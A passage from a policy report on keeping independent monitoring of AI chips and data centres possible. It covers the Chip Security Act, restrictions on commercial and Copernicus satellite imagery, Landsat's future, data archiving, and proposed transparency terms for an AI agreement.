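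No US law required location checks as of early December 2026. The main proposal is the Chip Security Act, introduced in Congress in May 2025. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 42–0 in March 2026, according to ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화*. In November, lawmakers were negotiating whether to add its provisions to the annual defence authorisation bill, and House leaders of both parties supported including some chip restrictions. On 4 December, The Korea Times listed the Act among bills still awaiting passage.

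Press accounts differ on what the committee's version would require. Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling* describes location verification as mandatory, while ZDNet Korea reports that the bill does not force companies to add tracking technology. The bill's text, as quoted in Rehman's *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026), supports ZDNet Korea. Exported chips would need a "chip security mechanism" within a year of enactment, but periodic audits at the buyer's site would count as one, and the Commerce Department would choose among the options. Rehman objects that an owner who can predict an audit can prepare for it, which is a serious weakness when the goods can be moved by lorry.

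The industry's main objection is that the technology may not work. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, says Nvidia staff told him privately that tracking was feasible, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Foster has nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not confirm his account. But Nvidia now requires some customers to install a tool of this kind, which makes it hard to argue that the basic idea is infeasible. The tool has not yet been shown to work against owners who try to fool it.

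Nvidia and the Commerce Department could learn far more about where chips are from location checks than from any customs database. Journalists and researchers would see the results only if the company or the agency published them, or if a member of Congress did what Mast did with the licence records.

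## Ways to make monitoring less dependent on one government or vendor

Without waiting for a government to change its rules, monitors can buy data from vendors in different countries, use public satellites and keep their own copies of the data. These steps wouldn't stop a government from restricting vendors. Only a binding promise between governments could do that, and an international agreement on AI would be a natural place for one.

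### Buying from several jurisdictions

A second imagery contract adds protection against government restrictions only if a different government controls the satellites. Apollo Mapping in the United States and UP42 in Berlin both resell Airbus images, but those images come from the same satellites under French law, so the two resellers count as one source.

To check how much it depends on any one government, a monitoring group can list the sources it could use for each task, cross out those that one government can block, and count the rest. It can then repeat the count for every other government that can block a source, and plan for the case that leaves the fewest sources. The table shows these counts for a hypothetical group that monitors wars and data centres.

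| Task | Sources the group uses | Left if the US restricts its own | Left if the US and EU states both do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count cooling units at a known site | Vantor, BlackSky, Airbus, SI Imaging Services | 2 | 1 |
| See through cloud | Umbra, Capella, Sentinel-1 | 1 | 0 |
| Date a building's construction | PlanetScope, Landsat, Sentinel-2 | 1 | 0 |
| Find damage that nobody has reported | Planet's daily archive | 0 | 0 |

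Foreign contracts would have helped with the first three tasks in 2026, when newsrooms found substitutes for some American images. They don't help with the last task, because no foreign vendor sells a daily archive like Planet's. The count also overstates the protection if governments cooperate or vendors all become cautious at once, as they did over Gaza in 2023.

Buying regularly from a second supplier is expensive. At LandInfo's prices, one new Pléiades Neo image of a single site every month would cost $39,000 a year. A small organisation could instead buy an archive image from Airbus's older satellites every three months, for about $1,240 a year. That would keep an account open and show whether the vendor still delivers images of the region, but it would not add new pictures to the archive.

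Other customers have already started to diversify. In May 2026, European companies told SpaceNews that energy traders, insurers, shipping operators and media organisations were coming to them because American vendors had stopped supplying images of the Gulf, according to Antena 3's *UE întârzie, la cererea SUA, publicarea imaginilor din Golful Oman*. More commercial customers would make European vendors less dependent on defence ministries, though nobody has published figures on the size of the shift.

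Different trade data vendors can also depend on the same government. Panjiva and ImportGenius both get their American manifests from US customs, so subscribing to both is no protection if Congress closes those records. A better second source is a vendor with records from the country at the other end of the trade. Those records also provide mirror data, the trading partner's account of the same trade.

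### Copernicus and the delay over the Gulf of Oman

Nobody can buy exclusive rights to Copernicus data, and no vendor risks losing a defence contract by releasing them, but EU law allows restrictions on access. The regulation behind the programme, as quoted by Europalov, a Norwegian website on EU law, combines a "free, full and open data policy" with security requirements "where appropriate". The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) No 1159/2013* (2013) sets criteria for restricting access. Geoawesome's *The EU Put a 24-Hour Delay on Copernicus Data* explains that the Commission can limit data that could affect the security of the EU or its members, but should keep interruptions to a minimum.

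In 2026 the EU restricted Copernicus data at the United States' request, using a separate procedure for threats to its space programme. On 26 May the US asked for a 24-hour delay on Sentinel-1 and Sentinel-2 data covering part of the Gulf of Oman. Also that month, Antoine Rostand, president of the French analysis company Kayrros, told SpaceNews that Copernicus was still working without restriction. EU governments approved the delay on 13 July in the Council of the EU's *Decisión (PESC) 2026/1716 del Consejo* (2026). The stated aim was to prevent other states or armed groups from using the data to threaten the interests of the EU, its members or their allies. Geoawesome notes that the public documents contain no evidence that anyone had done so.

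The annex to the EU's decision to delay the release of satellite images over the Gulf lists five coordinates for the affected zone. They enclose about 105,000 square kilometres of open sea, and the nearest corner is roughly 400 kilometres from the Strait of Hormuz. The zone contains no bases, ports or towns, so the delay affects almost only people who track ships. The Straits Times' *EU grants US request to delay release of satellite images over Gulf* wrongly describes the zone as the region where strikes were taking place, and Geoawesome wrongly says its boundary was not published.

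The delay is a substantial change for ship trackers. Sentinel-1 data reached users in less than three hours on average during most of 2023, according to Geoawesome, and a ship travelling at 15 knots covers more than 600 kilometres in a day. The delay would also hide naval vessels, which is presumably why the United States wanted it while blockading Iran.

The decision gives no end date, and the Commission told the news outlet Euractiv that the delay would last as long as necessary. On 29 July the Council of the EU's *Corrección de errores de la Decisión (PESC) 2026/1716 del Consejo* (2026) declared the publication of the decision null and void, without giving a reason. This probably did not end the delay, because the decision is addressed only to the Commission, and under the EU treaties such a decision takes effect when the addressee is notified, whether or not it is published. In October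 Hilotin (2026), in *Eye in the sky*, reported that a Sentinel-2 image showed 19 simultaneous transfers of energy cargo near the Omani port of Sohar. The image does not establish whether the delay had ended, because Sohar is about 300 kilometres west of the zone.

An earlier restriction was even less transparent. In April 2025, when Houthi forces in Yemen were attacking ships, Sentinel-2 images of the Red Sea disappeared for 24 to 48 hours at a time, according to Hunterbrook Media's *EU Restricts Public Access to Satellite Imagery Over Red Sea*. Some of the gaps coincided with announcements by the EU's naval escort mission. The Commission replied that the images were "still accessible", but they were accessible only after the delay. Hunterbrook says its affiliated investment firm took no position related to the article, and readers can check Hunterbrook's before-and-after screenshots.

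A Commission spokesperson called the 2026 delay a technical measure and a common practice among satellite operators, Antena 3 reports. An official said the Commission was also considering tighter rules for data on war areas, according to Aviation Week's *EC Mulls More Restrictive Distribution Of Sensitive Data*. A one-day delay is easy to defend and would not have prevented any of the work on bombed buildings or data centres. But Washington persuaded both Planet and the EU to hold back data in the same war, so monitors should not count Sentinel as fully independent of the United States.

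### The last government-owned Landsat

Landsat, the main free alternative to Sentinel-2, will continue, but with fewer satellites than planned. CJR's report that the Trump administration had defunded the next mission is out of date. The administration did propose cancelling Landsat Next, a group of three satellites that would have passed over each place about every six days, according to Space Daily. NASA's *Landsat Next Mission Alternatives Assessment Team (MAAT) Co-Chair’s Report* (2025) then compared ten cheaper designs, and the agencies settled on a single satellite, Landsat 10.

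USGS's *Landsat 10* gives a launch date of 2031 and says the data will be free and unrestricted. The satellite will have a ground sample distance of 10 to 20 metres in its main bands, compared with 30 metres now. Its thermal ground sample distance will be 60 metres, so a hall 300 metres long and 100 metres wide would cover about eight thermal pixels instead of the current three. That would make it easier to tell whether a large data centre is running. But the satellite will pass over each place only every 18 days, or about 20 times a year, compared with about 45 times for Landsat 8 and 9 together.

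NASA expected to award the spacecraft contract on 30 December 2026, according to USGS (2026). Landsat 8 has been in orbit since 2013 and Landsat 9 since 2021, so either could fail before the new satellite is ready.

The Landsat programme may no longer be public after Landsat 10. The administration's budget request for 2027 would fund "one final government satellite", according to Hill Heat's *A Review of the President’s Budget Request* (2026). The Congressional Research Service's *The U.S. Geological Survey (USGS)* (2026) quotes the plan to follow it with a "phased transition to a commercial solution". Landsat 10 has a design life of five years, so a launch in 2031 guarantees public data only until about 2036.

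Congress may not agree to the proposed cuts. For 2026, it gave the USGS $528.8 million more than the administration had requested. In June 2026, a House committee again recommended funding that "pushes back sharply" against the cuts, according to *FY2027 Appropriations Update* (Villafranca, 2026).

The United States tried a commercial Landsat before, in the 1980s, when it handed the programme to a private company that charged up to about $4,400 for one scene. Congress returned Landsat to public control in the same 1992 Act that created the imaging licences, and the data have been free since 2008, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Landsat Next on the Horizon*. A new commercial operator need not charge users if the government buys the data under an open licence. But that operator would be a licensed American company with one dominant customer, much like the vendors that withheld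 images in 2026.

### Common Space and the choice of a jurisdiction

Common Space, a non-profit that Bill Greer co-founded, wants to build high-resolution satellites for humanitarian groups and journalists. Civil society would own and operate them independently of any government, according to Fast Forward's *Common Space*. MapScaping reports that the images would have an open licence and that each pixel would cover 50 to 70 centimetres of ground. At that resolution, an analyst could count the cooling units at a data centre but not their fans. Humanitarian groups would get the data free, while companies and governments would pay for the system.

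If it works, the plan would address the commercial pressure on vendors better than any other remedy. An operator with no defence contracts can refuse a request more easily, and open licences would let anyone copy the images and check published findings against them. But Common Space is a very small organisation founded in 2025 and still has to raise the money for a satellite. A single satellite also couldn't replace Planet's daily coverage.

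CJR says that Common Space needs a jurisdiction outside US control. Incorporating abroad would not be enough if Americans controlled the satellite, because they would still need a US licence. The project cannot avoid governments altogether, since every private satellite needs some state's authorisation.

Leaving the United States could make access worse. Foreign vendors already sell images at 50 centimetres, so a US-licensed satellite with that resolution would probably be in Tier 1 and exempt from limited-operations directives. In Germany, images this sharp would be subject to the five-day wait and would need permits for listed areas such as Gaza. A Canadian minister could order the operator to stop a service and forbid it to explain why. Common Space should compare what each government can do to an operator that refuses to cooperate, not just look for a country outside the United States.

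Funding could bring back the old dependence. Greer told CJR that he wants to avoid "a financial entanglement with the US government or any government", but the plan relies partly on governments as paying members. Capping the share of income from any one government would reduce the risk but would make the satellite harder to fund.

The open licence also makes misuse harder to prevent. A vendor can refuse a customer it suspects of working for an armed group, but once Common Space gives an image to one aid agency, anyone who receives it may pass it on. In practice, Common Space's main safeguard would be to delay releasing images that show troops or people fleeing, and it would need to publish rules for doing so before it first covers a war.

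### Copies made before a crisis

Routinely saving copies of images and trade data is the cheapest remedy and the only one that works when a vendor removes images it has already released, as Planet did in April 2026. The copies also help if a public source, such as Landsat or the US ship manifests, closes.

Monitors can easily store free data. A square of 10 by 10 kilometres contains a million Sentinel-2 pixels, or about 8 megabytes in the four sharpest bands. At one image every five days, a year of images of 100 sites would take less than 60 gigabytes. Saving them automatically would give monitors a "before" picture of each site for any later investigation.

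Licence terms are a bigger obstacle for commercial images. Under a single-user licence like LandInfo's, a newsroom that keeps a copy may not be allowed to share it with an outside expert or a rival newspaper for checking. Airbus's archive service lets customers view images online or download them, according to a promotional article on Geoawesome. A customer who only views the images will have no copy if Airbus withdraws them.

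When monitors renew a contract, they could ask for the right to keep downloaded images after the subscription ends, show them to reviewers, and deposit copies with a university or library. Newsrooms buying together would have a better chance of getting these terms than one newsroom alone. A vendor might accept a deposit if the library released an image only after the vendor withdrew it, because the library would then not compete with the vendor's sales.

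A copy also has to be credible years later. On the day of the download, a monitor can compute and publish a digital fingerprint of the file, a short code that changes if anyone alters the image. Others can then confirm that the file has not changed since that day. The fingerprint does not prove that the vendor produced the image, so the monitor should also keep the order confirmation and the technical data that came with the image.

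A monitor can save US manifest data each day, before importers opt out of disclosure. But neither this archive nor one of satellite images covers events after a restriction begins. For example, if imagery is restricted before an attack on a base, archived images can show what the base looked like earlier but not what the attack destroyed.

### What arms control treaties protect

In 1972, the United States and the Soviet Union faced a related problem because each relied on spy satellites to check the other's missiles, and either could have tried to blind the satellites or hide the missiles. In that year's Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, each promised not to interfere with the other's national technical means of verification, which included satellites, and not to impede them by deliberately concealing things. Later treaties repeated these promises, up to New START, which expired in February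 2026.

Some treaties also required the parties to make satellite monitoring easier. Under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, the United States could ask the Soviet Union up to six times a year to open the roofs at a base for certain mobile missiles and leave the missiles in view for 12 hours. An AI agreement could similarly require data center owners to leave cooling units and generators uncovered.

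These clauses would not protect a private vendor's sales. Suppose the United States and China signed an AI agreement with the 1972 wording, and Washington then asked Planet to withhold images of an American campus. Washington would have kept its promise, because the wording protects only the other party's own means of verification, and Chinese spy satellites could still photograph the campus. A newspaper, or a government without satellites, would lose its source and have no right to complain.

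A state could argue that images it regularly buys have become part of those means. That argument might work against a country that jammed a vendor's satellite to keep the state from getting images. It is much weaker against a government that restricts vendors under its own jurisdiction, because refusing to sell an image does not interfere with equipment the buyer controls.

The Open Skies Treaty of 1992 came closer to shared access. Its members could fly unarmed aircraft over each other's territory at short notice, with cameras limited to a resolution of 30 centimetres. Any member could buy copies of the images from any flight, so a country without satellites could see the same pictures as the United States. But members could use the images only for the purposes of the treaty, so the press could not use them. The treaty no longer covers its two most important members, because the United States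 left in 2020 and Russia in 2021.

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons, has bought commercial satellite images since the early 2000s. It compares them with states' declarations and uses them to watch sites its inspectors cannot enter, as in North Korea since 2009. Wall, in *Debrief*, calls such imagery a cornerstone of nuclear monitoring and reports that inspectors want better systems.

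An AI agency could buy images in the same way, with far more money and authority than a newsroom, but it would depend on the same vendors. No treaty obliges a vendor to sell to the IAEA, and the IAEA does not generally publish the images it buys. Its example supports guaranteeing inspectors a supply of images, but it does not help outsiders check the inspectors' conclusions.

### Terms for an AI agreement

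Published proposals for verifying AI agreements mostly deal with what governments and inspectors could learn. Wasil and colleagues, for example, treat remote sensing and customs data as methods that a state can use without the other side's cooperation. That holds for a state with its own satellites and customs service, but others would have to buy images and records that a government may restrict. The chip reports that Grunewald and Fist propose would go to the Commerce Department. An agreement could give outsiders access as well with four promises:

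1. No party will order, ask or pay a vendor to withhold images of a declared AI data centre or reduce their detail, except for a delay under these terms.
2. A party that wants a delay, over a declared site or anywhere else, will publish a map of the area, the starting date, the reason and the name of the responsible official within 48 hours.
3. No image will be delayed by more than 14 days. Vendors will keep taking pictures during the delay and release all of them afterwards.
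4. Each party will publish its customs records for listed AI chips and servers within 60 days, including the sender, the recipient, the model, the quantity and the value, whether the goods travelled by sea, air or land.

The first promise has to cover requests and payments as well as orders, because the United States made a request in 2026 and a payment in 2001, and a ban on orders alone would have prevented neither. Since a government can make a request by telephone, vendors would also have to report any such contact to whatever body supervises the agreement.

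A two-week delay would protect most troop movements and still let monitors track construction that takes a year or more. Under these terms, Planet would have released its 9 March 2026 images of Stargate UAE by 23 March. The second and third promises apply everywhere because, if they covered only declared sites, a government could hide an undeclared campus by restricting imagery of the region around it.

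The fourth promise lists chips by model because HS codes do not distinguish AI servers from office computers. Publishing the records two months late would make them nearly useless to cargo thieves. If both the exporting and importing countries published them, monitors could compare the two sets. Companies would object that competitors could see their suppliers and purchases. This objection is stronger than it is for ordinary ship manifests because a chip order reveals how fast a company plans to expand. A compromise would be to publish quantities by country and give company names only to accredited researchers, but then a government would decide who qualifies.

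In the United States, the last promise would need an act of Congress, since current law makes only ship manifests public. The promises on imagery would probably need one too, because otherwise the Commerce Department could issue a directive with no end date if a future defence secretary requested it.

### Wartime exceptions and the risk of helping attackers

Governments will not give up the power to hide their forces in a war. Arms control treaties usually let a party withdraw on a few months' notice if extraordinary events threaten its supreme interests, and an AI agreement would presumably do the same. A government at war might also break a promise to keep imagery available, since the harm from an image could come long before any penalty for restricting it.

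The promises would still be useful if they held only in peacetime. Most AI data centres are far from any war, and a government that restricted images of a campus in Texas would have to declare an exception or visibly break the agreement. The EU's decision on the Gulf of Oman shows that a government can publish the area, the reason and the requesting country without revealing where any ship is. But that decision had no end date, and its publication was withdrawn. An agreement should therefore make every exception expire automatically after, say, 30 days unless the government publishes a new decision.

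Attackers are harder to guard against. A 14-day delay would not stop an armed group that has no satellites from using a high-resolution image to find a data centre's chillers or check whether a strike had hit them.

When a campus is under threat, the public could be limited for a time to images at about 3 metres, which show new halls but not individual chillers, while inspectors keep receiving the sharpest ones. Journalists would then have to trust the inspectors' estimate of the site's power until the full images came out. This would weaken verification, but less than in the Gulf in 2026, where no inspectors were watching either.
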